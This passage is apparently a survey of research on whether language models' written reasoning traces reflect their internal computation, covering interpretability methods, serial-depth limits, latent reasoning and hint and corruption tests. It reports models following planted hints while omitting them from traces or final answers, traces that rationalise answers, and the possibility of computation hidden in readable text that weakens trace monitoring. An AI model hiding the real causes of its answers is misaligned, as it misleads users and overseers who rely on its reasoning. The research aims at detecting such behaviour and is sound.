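# Checking a language model's reasoning from the inside: methods, evidence and limits

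## Written reasoning, hidden computation and what has to be shown

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Many of these models now write out a series of steps before they answer a hard question. The network computes its answer through arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and nothing in its design forces the written steps to match that arithmetic. Readers tend to take the steps as an account of how the model reached its answer, which they sometimes are. To find out whether the steps match the arithmetic, researchers have to examine the arithmetic or interfere with it. Most of the methods for this come from mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies a network's internal parts to work out how it computes its output.

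### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. Software first cuts the input text into tokens, words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the rest of the model's computation as a series of additions to these lists.

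The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads bring in information from elsewhere in the text. For the token at hand, a head computes a weight for that token and for each one before it, takes a transformed copy of the numbers at those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the current token's list. A feed-forward block then processes each token's list on its own and adds its result too. If h(l) is a token's list after layer l, then, leaving out some rescaling,

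h(l) = h(l − 1) + attention(l) + feed-forward(l).

A hidden state is the list of numbers that the model holds for one token at one layer. The residual stream is the running total of what the model's components add through the layers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared memory that the components keep updating. Because the final state is a sum, a researcher can split it into what each component added.

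After the last layer, the model converts the last token's final state into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Software then picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each run through all the layers is called a forward pass and yields one token.

This loop allows a written step to be a real cause of the answer. Once the model has written "13", every later pass has "13" in its input. The attention heads in those passes use the hidden states at that position rather than the bare word, and these states can hold results that the model computed there and never wrote down. The early part of a text can therefore affect the late part through both the written words and the hidden states, but a reader can see only the words.

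### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the text that a model writes before its answer; much of the literature calls it a chain of thought. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, use a small example that will serve for most of what follows. The question asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, and the prompt tells the model to think step by step. A typical trace runs:

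1. The perimeter is the sum of all the sides.
2. The question gives two sides, so the hypotenuse is missing.
3. By the Pythagorean theorem, a² + b² = c².
4. c² = 25 + 144 = 169.
5. c = 13 cm.
6. 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm.

Models will often write out reasoning steps on request. A reasoning model is one that its developers have trained to work through problems this way, usually at much greater length. Early examples were OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025. The training relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and a reward strengthens whatever it did in the successful attempts. In the simplest scheme, the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. Other schemes also grade the individual steps for correctness. Under either kind of scheme, a model can receive the full reward even if its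 written steps played no part in producing the answer.

A reasoning trace differs from an explanation that a model gives afterwards, when someone asks why it answered as it did. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, points out that such an explanation comes from a separate computation that already has the answer in its input. That computation could draw on whatever drove the decision, or it could produce a plausible story from the answer alone. A trace comes before the answer, so it could be part of the cause.

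### Validity, dependence and omission

A model that reasons in writing has reasoning integrity if the steps it presents are the ones that produce its answer, with no others hidden. It is transparent if an observer can find out which steps produced the answer, whether from the text or from the model's internals. A model that copies an answer without saying so and then writes algebra to justify it lacks integrity, but it is still transparent to a researcher who can see the copying in its hidden states. Most papers use neither term and instead discuss faithfulness, which is how far a trace or an explanation describes the computation that produced the answer.

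People who ask whether a model "really" reasoned its way to an answer may be asking whether the written steps are valid (each follows from what came before), whether the answer depends on those steps, or whether the steps leave out something that influenced the answer. A mathematician can check validity by reading the steps, without access to the model. Dependence and omission are facts about the computation, so reading one trace, however carefully, cannot settle them.

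Barez and colleagues counted how often researchers in 1,000 papers rely on traces as explanations. They also divide faithfulness into four requirements. All four rest on the idea of a causal abstraction, a simplified account of a computation that keeps the important causes and relates them correctly. A trace therefore doesn't have to mention every number in the network, just as a good account of why a bridge fell doesn't have to mention every bolt.

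*Causal relevance* concerns whether individual steps affect the answer. If someone can replace an assertion in the trace with its negation and still get the same answer, the assertion had no effect. In the triangle example, one might change step 5 to read 14 cm and let the model continue. An answer of 31 would show that the step mattered, whereas 30 would suggest that the model got its 13 from somewhere else.

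*Causal dependence* requires the conclusion to come from the reasoning and not from some other source. Here Barez and colleagues add the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the prompt. A model may copy this line into step 6 and conclude that the perimeter is 32 cm, without mentioning that the line came from the prompt. The first five steps are still present and correct, but the answer did not come from them.

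The example is a thought experiment, and it involves more than one kind of fault. The final answer might well depend on step 6 as written, in the sense that changing the 32 there to 33 would change the conclusion. But step 6 does not come from the steps above it, and the trace omits its true origin. That omission is a failure of *completeness*, the requirement that the reasoning disclose every critical cause of the conclusion. Barez and colleagues allow for this overlap, since they classify rationalising a biased answer as a breach of relevance, dependence and completeness together.

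The planted sum also shows how little a check for validity can do. A reader can see that 5, 12 and 13 do not add up to 32. But if the planted line had given the correct total, 30, a model could have copied it in the same way, and the resulting trace would have matched the honest one word for word.

The last requirement is *soundness*, which means that the steps should meet the normal standards of correct reasoning. Barez and colleagues call it "not a strict requirement", because a model can itself reason badly, but a few lines later they describe all four properties as jointly necessary. The first position seems right. A model that miscalculates the hypotenuse as 14, uses 14 in the sum and answers 31 has faithfully reported its mistake. In another example from their paper, a model calculates the hypotenuse as 16, then refers without comment to "the hypotenuse length of 13" and reaches the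 correct perimeter. This trace is unfaithful even though the answer is right, because following the steps literally would give 33. Barez and colleagues class this silent correction as a failure of relevance, completeness and soundness, but not necessarily of dependence, since even a wrong calculation of the hypotenuse may have helped the model reach its conclusion.

One objection is that this standard is too strict, since people rationalise too and nobody demands that a doctor's stated reasons match the activity of her neurons. Barez and colleagues reply that others can check a professional's account against documents, that training can teach a model to keep an aim out of its text, and that inspecting a model's internals is permissible where inspecting a person's thoughts is not. The last reply is the strongest, but only to the extent that the inspection methods work. They also accept that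 a trace can be useful without meeting the standard. A monitor that scans traces for signs of misconduct needs only some of the evidence to appear in the text, not a full account of the computation.

### A ladder of claims

Researchers use a few tools to test dependence and completeness from the inside. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen piece of information from hidden states. Ablation removes a component or a direction from the computation, for instance by setting an attention head's output to zero, to see what depends on it. Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from another and measures how much the prediction changes (*A Circuit for Plural Reference*, 2026). A feature is a direction in the hidden states, meaning a fixed pattern of proportions among the numbers, that stands for one recognisable concept. Researchers look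 for directions rather than single neurons because a neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

Each tool produces a number that is easy to over-interpret. Eftekharizadeh distinguishes four claims (present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used), which increase in strength. The first is that the information is present in the hidden states. The second is that a component gets credit for an effect on the output, and the third is that intervening there changes the output. The fourth is that the output depends on the information itself, not merely on the place that stores it.

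A hypothetical example shows why none of these establishes the next. Suppose the triangle question has a note under it, "Sam got 32", and the model writes its six steps and answers 32. A researcher wants to know whether the note caused that answer.

She trains a probe on thousands of similar prompts, and it recovers Sam's number from the hidden states at layer 12 with 99 per cent accuracy. The information is present there, as expected, since the number is in the prompt and attention can carry it forward. Another probe would probably recover Sam's name just as well, though nobody would think the model uses the name to do the arithmetic.

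Next she adds up what each component contributes to the score for "32". The states that the probe reads so well turn out to contribute almost nothing, while one attention head in a later layer supplies most of the total. That head now has the credit, but so far the credit is bookkeeping. When she ablates the head, the model may go on answering 32, because other components take over the work. Barez and colleagues mention research on exactly this kind of redundancy, under the name of the Hydra effect. (Some researchers assign credit by ablation in the first place, which brings the two claims closer together. Even then the head may only be one that the model needs for writing any number after an equals sign.)

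Suppose instead that interfering with the head does change the model's output. The researcher patches in the head's output from a run where the note read "Sam got 34", and the probability of "32" falls sharply. Then she patches in its output from a run where the note read "Sam went home", and the probability falls just as far. Inserting a foreign state in the middle of the computation was enough to cause the drop, so the first result doesn't prove that Sam's number mattered.

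To show causal use, she must also find that inserting a state from the run with 34 pushes the answer towards 34, and that inserting one from a run with 36 pushes it towards 36. Both effects should be larger than the effect of a similar-sized replacement that carries no number. This is essentially how Eftekharizadeh defines causal access. Making the comparison fair is a difficult problem that needs its own body of research.

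Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found something very like the invented case in a real model. He studied attention heads in three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ablating a set of five heads damaged the model's ability to add and subtract clock times. Probes could decode from the heads which kind of task the prompt posed, and restoring the leading head's original output at the prompt positions repaired 82 per cent of the damage. Quirke then moved that head's state from an addition prompt into a matched subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. In a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, the corresponding rise was 1.338. The patch had therefore carried over the general context of a prompt and nothing specific to addition, although the earlier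 results would usually be taken to mean that the head is involved in selecting the operation. No head he tested passed all of his tests, but he ran the full transfer test in only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and he does not claim that no transferable state exists elsewhere.

The "ladder" is a loose image. Quirke orders his evidence differently, with ablation at the bottom and probing above it. A higher claim can also be true without the lower ones. For example, a model could store Sam's number in a form that a simple probe cannot read and still use it.

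*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a single case. A probe that predicts when a model will refuse a request establishes an association. Patching that changes the refusal rate over a set of prompts establishes an average effect under the test conditions, but does not show that the researchers have found the refusal mechanism. Whether step 5 produced the answer in a particular trace is a counterfactual question about what the answer would have been if that step had been different. An average over other prompts does not answer this question, and the answer for one prompt may not hold for others.

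It is harder still to show that a written trace is complete. A well-designed intervention can support the claim that step 5 helped to produce the answer, but showing that no unwritten cause contributed means ruling out everything else in the network. Under an asymmetric rule that Eftekharizadeh proposes for such cases, a test that fails to find causal use supports only "not established" for the pathway tested, because the information may have travelled by another route or in a form the test could not detect. Finding a copied sum in the hidden states is therefore stronger evidence that a trace is dishonest than finding none is that it is honest.

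## How much reasoning a model can do without writing it down

We can argue that hidden reasoning is limited without having to find it inside the model. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so the model can do only a limited number of operations in sequence before it has to produce a token. A calculation that needs more steps in sequence must pass some intermediate result through the text, unless the model has another way to carry results from its last layer back to its first.

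### Counting serial steps

Many calculations involve a lot of work but few steps that must be done in order. Adding a million numbers, for example, takes 20 rounds if each round adds the remaining numbers in pairs. Other calculations are serial, because each step needs the result of the one before. Each layer of a transformer does many operations at once but needs the output of the layer below, so transformers are very good at the first kind of calculation and limited at the second.

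Attention doesn't remove this limit. A later token can use hidden states from earlier positions, but a result first produced by layer 30 can only feed into layer 31 or above. Only the chosen token goes from the last layer back to the first. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations that a system can perform between one humanly readable point and the next.

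Assuming, crudely, that each layer can complete one step of a task, a 40-layer model needs at least three passes to complete 100 steps that each depend on the last. The first pass gets to step 40 at best and writes the result as a token. The second starts from that token and reaches step 80, and the third finishes. The model therefore has to write at least two intermediate results, but it can leave out the other 97. The triangle problem from the previous section needs only a few dependent operations (square, add, take the root, add again), so a 40-layer model may not need to write any intermediate results.

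A finer count uses elementary operations on pairs of numbers. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate the depth of a standard transformer as

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the number of values in a hidden state, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from adding in pairs. With 40 layers, 4,096 values and 32,768 tokens, each layer contributes 48 + 15 + 17 = 80 operations, and the whole pass has a depth of about 3,200. A trace of 500 tokens allows a chain of up to 1.6 million operations, with at most 3,200 between one token and the next.

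These are upper bounds on what the architecture permits, and a trained model may use far less. The totals also depend on which operations count as elementary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a different set and get bounds from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 3,200 above.

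### What the theorems prove

Complexity theorists have a more general version of the argument, based on threshold circuits. These are networks of simple gates that can, for example, check whether most of their inputs are on. TC⁰ is the class of problems these circuits can solve with a constant number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input's length. *Let Me Think!* (2025) derives from earlier work that any transformer of bounded depth can be approximated to within a tiny error by some function in TC⁰. If standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, such a transformer cannot decide in one pass, for graphs of every size, whether a path connects two given points.

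Adding depth to a transformer extends what it can compute much more effectively than adding width. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a transformer with fixed depth would probably need its width to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length to solve problems outside TC⁰. If the number of layers instead grows with the logarithm of the input length, a transformer can solve the path problem. A written trace that grows only logarithmically still leaves the model within TC⁰.

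Longer traces let transformers solve problems outside TC⁰. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that constant-depth transformers with no trace, or with one of constant length, can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰ if their hidden states can grow with the input. A constant-depth transformer that writes T tokens can simulate a circuit with T gates, a result that *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) cites from earlier work. With traces of suitable length, transformers can solve the problems in LOGSPACE (those solvable with logarithmic memory) and PTIME (those solvable in polynomial time). With no limit on length, they can simulate any Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes the typical proof, in which the written tokens record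 the machine's state and memory, and each forward pass carries out one of its steps.

The theorems concern what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't rule out a 40-layer model solving the path problem on a particular 20-point graph without writing out steps. They also show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The path problem is a safer example of a problem that fixed depth can't solve than parity (whether a string has an even number of ones). *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, lists parity among such problems, but threshold circuits can count, and parity is in TC⁰.

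Experiments fit the theory loosely. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a 2021 result in which a 6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 20.6 to 5.2 per cent when researchers trained it to answer without intermediate steps. The drop should not be attributed entirely to depth, because school problems need only a handful of steps and models can answer some two-step questions in one pass. Calculations may also be easier to learn when the training text spells them out.

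### Why a necessary trace can still mislead

If a task exceeds the depth of one pass, the trace must carry information, but that information may not match what a reader takes the words to mean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect traces to be readable mainly because models first learn to predict human text, and they warn that extensive reinforcement learning could weaken this effect. They also cite work showing that transformers can in principle undetectably hide a computation in ordinary-looking text.

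Extra tokens can improve a model's accuracy even when their content doesn't matter. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) discusses a 2024 study by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman that replaced reasoning steps with meaningless filler tokens. On some tasks, the filler preserved much of the benefit. Filler gives the model more positions, each with its own hidden states, where it can do more work in parallel. It adds no serial depth, because fixed symbols can't carry a result back to the first layer. If accuracy falls when a researcher deletes a reasoning trace, the researcher therefore still has to compare the trace with filler of the same length to tell whether its content mattered.

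A trace can also start out as a cause of the answer and stop being one during training. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, showed this in a transformer with three layers. They trained it on chains such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96,

in which every result is the remainder after division by 97. In some examples they replaced one of the first two numbers in the question with a random one, and in some they replaced the 18 in the written step. The final answer stayed correct for the original question. To find out which part the trained model relied on, they changed the written step themselves. If 18 becomes 50, a model that follows its steps should answer 31, and one that skips them should still answer 96.

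With clean data, the model followed the written step, even though working directly from the question would have predicted the training data equally well. Wang and colleagues suggest that training favours the simpler rule, which here means one operation instead of two. In support, they found that when the first step combined two operations, making it harder to skip, it took more noise before the model began to skip it.

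Noise in the written steps eventually outweighed this preference. When 1 per cent of questions and 10 per cent of steps contained errors, the model at first followed the step. It then entered a phase where it spread its probability almost evenly over the possible answers whenever the question and step disagreed. By the end it answered from the question and ignored the step, which it still wrote. With 10 per cent errors in both, it stayed in the middle phase. With 10 per cent in the questions and 1 per cent in the steps, it kept following the steps.

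A model can learn to write steps and ignore them even with no incentive to deceive. In this experiment, the question predicted the answer more reliably than the written step did. The depth argument doesn't rule this out, because both operations fit into three layers. It is unclear how far the result applies to large models, because the experiment had one written step per problem and trained the model with next-token prediction, not the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models.

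### Reasoning in vectors

Developers can also give a model another route from its last layer to its first. In a design called COCONUT, the model uses its final hidden state as the next input, instead of a chosen token. It repeats this several times and then answers in words. Each hidden state fed back this way is called a continuous thought, and it can hold much more than the identity of one word. COCONUT is one form of latent reasoning, in which the intermediate steps stay in hidden states. Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before producing a token, are another.

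Both designs multiply the hidden depth. If the 40-layer model took 500 steps in vectors instead of words, its chain of 1.6 million operations would contain no readable intermediate step.

The size of the increase depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, produces a block of text by refining it repeatedly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its opaque depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people cannot read the information passed between refinements, and at 1.1 times if they can. Sheffield and colleagues try to settle such cases with a rule. Roughly, a point counts as readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable tokens there, has gained no other kinds of output, and has not been modified to treat the tokens as another kind of data. Anyone who knows the design can apply the rule before training starts, but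 this also means the measure doesn't change if the model's written reasoning later turns into gibberish.

By this measure, no open model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000. Sheffield and colleagues also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They think greater depth may have helped make Astra's traces harder to monitor, but the public evidence doesn't establish this.

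### What continuous thoughts contain

Two 2026 studies looked for reasoning steps in these vectors. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) worked with CODI, which trains a model to reproduce a written trace's effect in six vectors. At each step, their small transformer had to multiply a running number by the next input, add 1, and keep the remainder after division by 50. Because Liang and Pan knew every intermediate value, they could check for each one.

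On problems with two updates, the value after the first update could be read from all six vectors, but patching showed that it played a role in fewer of them. Liang and Pan corrupted the second input and then restored the original hidden states at different positions. This recovered up to 100 per cent of the answers at the marker before the vectors, around 80 per cent at the first vector and, in the earlier layers, around 70 per cent at the second. It recovered none from the third vector on, although those vectors still held the value. The last input went by a separate route, directly to the position where the model answers.

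With three updates, the model formed both intermediate values. With four or more, the researchers could usually read only the last one or two values, even in problems with 31 updates. Giving the model up to 20 vectors didn't produce a longer chain. When they divided by a prime number such as 41 instead of 50, accuracy dropped sharply and even the late values disappeared.

Much of this follows from the arithmetic. If an input is 25, multiplying the running number by it and dividing by 50 leaves a remainder of 0 or 25, which preserves only whether the running number was even or odd. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50 and discard some information, so the last few inputs often nearly determine the answer. When the divisor is prime, no step discards information, and the answer depends on every input. The model thus seems to have learned a shortcut that works when the early inputs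 mostly don't matter. A probe could fail to read early values that are present, but the collapse in accuracy with primes is further evidence that they are absent.

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, studied continuous thoughts in models of up to 8 billion parameters and reached a more favourable verdict. A linear map could recover much of the hidden state for a written step from the corresponding continuous-thought vectors, and they describe these vectors as faithful encodings of the reasoning. Their interventions support a much weaker claim. Removing all the vectors changed only 10.7 per cent of answers, so the model evidently didn't need their contents for most of the problems. Replacing the whole sequence with one from another problem changed 2.5 per cent of answers, whereas doing the same with a written trace changed 95 per cent. Small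 edits to the vectors changed 21.5 and 24.1 per cent, but the researchers had chosen the direction of those edits to favour a particular answer, so this shows that editing the vectors can steer the model.

### Where the reasoning resides

Wang's position paper, which discusses filler tokens, argues that researchers should by default look for reasoning in the sequence of hidden states. It compares the hypothesis that reasoning happens mainly in those states with two rivals: that it happens mainly in the written text, and that extra computation helps whatever its form. Most experiments can't separate the three because asking for a written trace changes the text, the hidden states and the amount of computation at once.

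Wang therefore compared the best methods of each type on three models, using equal compute. Interventions on hidden states scored highest on a revised version of GSM8K, by 1.9 points. Written plans led by 2.3 points on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents, and extra computation led by 3.4 points on harder mathematics. No type was clearly best on programming problems. On the GSM8K problems, corrupting the text while preserving the relevant hidden states did less damage than corrupting those states while preserving the text. On HotpotQA, it did more.

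The margins are small, and the text was almost bound to matter in the HotpotQA experiment because the set-up made success depend on the written plan. Wang presents the latent view only as a default working hypothesis, not a verdict for every task. He says it would weaken the hypothesis if matched experiments repeatedly found that changing the text has more effect than changing hidden states, or that extra computation alone recovers the gains.

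In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) ask a different question: what counts as reasoning? Reasoning models solve problems by imitating a person thinking out loud, and by testing and revising the reasoning paths they produce. Kempt and Lavie consider this a form of reasoning, even if it lacks human grounding in the world and fails in odd places.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the two questions are separated. In the 100-step example, most of the intermediate results stay in hidden states, but the model can't continue the calculation without the two it writes down, so both the hidden and the written results are part of the reasoning. However, Kempt and Lavie's argument depends on models using their own text to produce what comes next. The three-layer transformer that wrote 18 − 19 and then ignored it was not doing that, although its text looked the same as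 that of a model that was.

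## Evidence from altering the prompt or the written steps

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on its written steps without looking inside the model. They change the prompt or the steps and see whether the answer changes. These tests have produced many of the puzzles that mechanistic work tries to explain, such as an answer that follows a hint that doesn't appear in the written steps.

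### Planted hints

In a hint test, the model first answers a multiple-choice question without help. The researcher then asks the question again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a complete trace would mention the hint.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They biased prompts towards certain answers, for instance by attributing an answer to an authority. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the models followed the bias without mentioning it in their traces. Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in 25 per cent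 of the cases where they had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. When reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit hints more often, the model mentioned them in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download them, with 7 to 685 billion parameters. He took 498 questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems. For each question he chose a wrong option at random and wrote several hints towards it. If the option was B, the hints ran roughly as follows:

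- a Stanford professor believes the answer is B;
- the model itself chose B in an earlier conversation;
- a tag in the prompt, labelled as the answer key, contains B;
- the automatic grader expects B;
- someone with unauthorised access to the answer key found that it is B.

A sixth hint, which moved the wrong option to first place, changed too few answers to analyse. The other five switched the answer to the hinted option in 10,276 runs, about a third of the total. Young's faithfulness rate is the share of these cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint.

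With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the overall acknowledgement rate was 69.7 per cent. It ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key most often (79.4 per cent) and their own supposed earlier answer least often (35.5 per cent). DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 per cent, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the gap to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

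A user who sees only the final response learns much less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of final responses did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. Young calls this suppression, though a model that gives short final answers would also leave out most of its other reasons.

All of these hints pointed to wrong answers, which may affect how often models mention them. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Young also ran each question only once without a hint. Some of the switches may be accidents, since almost any added text can change an uncertain answer. Requiring the new answer to match a random target removes many of these accidents but not all. A matched control, such as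 a sentence about a professor who expresses no opinion, would show how many remain.

### The rate depends on the judge

The measured rate at which models acknowledge a hint also depends on what counts as acknowledgement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares three automatic classifiers on the same 10,276 traces. A search for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", gave an acknowledgement rate of 74.4 per cent. A pipeline that passed the unmatched traces to a panel of three language models gave 82.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7 per cent.

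The disagreement was largest for the professor hint, where the pipeline classed 97.3 per cent of traces as faithful and Sonnet classed 53.9 per cent as faithful. The pipeline alone accepted 883 traces, and Sonnet alone accepted 2. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.06. A trace can easily meet one standard and fail the other, for example by mentioning the professor's opinion, working through some chemistry and then presenting the chemistry as the only reason for choosing the professor's option.

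The choice of classifier also changes which models and hints look worst. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the pipeline and seventh under Sonnet. Young concludes in a companion paper that models are less open about social pressure than about rule-breaking, but that pattern holds only under Sonnet. Under the pipeline, the professor hint had the highest rate of the five. Young doesn't claim that either classifier is correct, and he had no human labels to check them against. A single published percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the judge's instructions.

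### What silence about a hint proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the test itself in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They argue that a trace can omit the hint and still describe part of the real reasoning, because any account of a large computation in a few sentences must leave things out. They consider such a trace incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful.

One study first reproduced the usual result on three small models from the Llama and Gemma families. With three kinds of hint, at least 80 per cent of the traces that accompanied a switched answer did not mention the hint. The study then ran other tests on these traces. Replacing the whole trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 per cent for one model and hint. Another test retrained the model to unlearn one written step at a time, then checked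 whether the answer it gave without a trace changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces that could be tested contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. One such step is enough for a trace to pass, so longer traces have more chances to pass.

Their next experiment drew 128 samples per question and kept those that switched to the hinted answer. If c of n such samples mention the hint, the chance that a random k of them include at least one mention is

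faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over questions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the professor hint, this reached almost 0.9 at k = 16 for one model and stayed below 0.5 for the other two. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as a sign of incompleteness, since a model that had room for only some of its reasons would mention the hint in some samples and not in others.

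The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because drawing more samples doesn't give any single trace more space to mention the hint. If each trace had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning it, 16 samples would include at least one mention about 90 per cent of the time, even though 87 per cent of traces would still omit it. A person monitoring a model in use normally sees one trace. Extra samples also made almost no difference for two of the hints, an answer in the prompt's metadata and a pattern of black squares marking the right option.

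Zaman and Srivastava also used causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of a hint's effect that passes through the trace from the part that reaches the answer directly. They found that a trace can carry some of the effect without mentioning the hint. This is good evidence that such traces are not always added after the decision, with no effect on the answer. The same result would also be expected if the trace contained an invented argument for the hinted option, because later tokens can depend on an invented argument as much as on an honest one.

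The dispute is partly about definitions. Barez and colleagues hold that faithfulness requires completeness, while Zaman and Srivastava separate the two. On either definition, if a hint changed the answer but doesn't appear in the trace, the reader can't see that cause. With a suitable control, the hint test can show that the trace left out the hint's influence, but it doesn't show that the written steps had no effect on the answer.

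### Cutting and corrupting the steps

Researchers alter a model's written steps to see whether its answer depends on them. Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced several ways to do this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). In the triangle example, they might cut the trace after the Pythagorean theorem, change the hypotenuse from 13 to 14, or replace all six steps with dots. They also paraphrased traces, which can show whether a model relies on the exact wording. According to Young's summary of their findings, how much the answer depended on the trace varied substantially from task to task.

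Looking only at whether the answer changes misses smaller effects. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, therefore measure changes in the model's confidence, with a quantity they call Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD). A logit is a token's score before softmax. The procedure is as follows:

1. Collect traces that lead to the correct answer.
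2. Corrupt one step, for example by changing "15 × 2 = 30 eggs" to "15 × 2 = 32 eggs", and delete every step after it.
3. Discard corrupted versions whose length or fluency differs too much from the original.
4. Have the model answer from the original trace and from the corrupted one. In each case, subtract the highest score of any wrong token from the score of the correct one, and divide by a constant S to get the logit difference, LD.
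5. Calculate the proportional loss:

NLDD = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|.

If the correct token leads by 8 points after the clean trace and by 2 after the corrupted one, NLDD is 75. A value of 0 means the corruption had no effect, and a negative value means it increased the lead. Dividing by the clean lead puts different models on a common scale. Ye and colleagues chose S, the typical spread of a model's scores, for this purpose, but S cancels out because it is the same in every term for a given model.

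They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 problems from each of three tasks. Besides the school maths problems of GSM8K, they used Dyck-n, which requires the model to keep track of nested brackets, and PrOntoQA, which requires deductions about made-up categories ("every wumpus is a zumpus"). The mean NLDD values were:

| Model | Dyck-n | PrOntoQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6 | 20.6 | 96.7 |
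| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 8.0 | 84.3 | 96.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.4 | −52.5 | 61.5 |

Another table in the paper gives slightly higher values for Dyck-n. Gemma's value there is hard to interpret, because the model solved none of the problems and the method is supposed to use only correct answers. A probe could still read bracket depth from Gemma's hidden states with 82 per cent accuracy, so they contained information that the model did not turn into correct answers.

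On PrOntoQA, Gemma was right 99 per cent of the time and became more confident when a step was wrong. Ye and colleagues conclude that its trace was a rationalisation with no effect on the answer. But a trace with no effect would score about 0, and Gemma's score of −52.5 is a large effect in an unexpected direction, possibly because the corruption often adds a negation ("no wumpus is a zumpus"), which could push the model towards answering "false" regardless of the logic.

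Ye and colleagues also look for a "reasoning horizon", the step whose corruption does the most damage. They place it 70 to 85 per cent of the way through the trace and suggest that developers could cut the steps after it. Their table shows it in that range for only three of the nine combinations of model and task. In two others it is the last step, so there would be nothing to cut. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low score can also mean the earlier steps were already enough for the answer, because the method deletes everything after the corrupted step.

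### Steps with a backup

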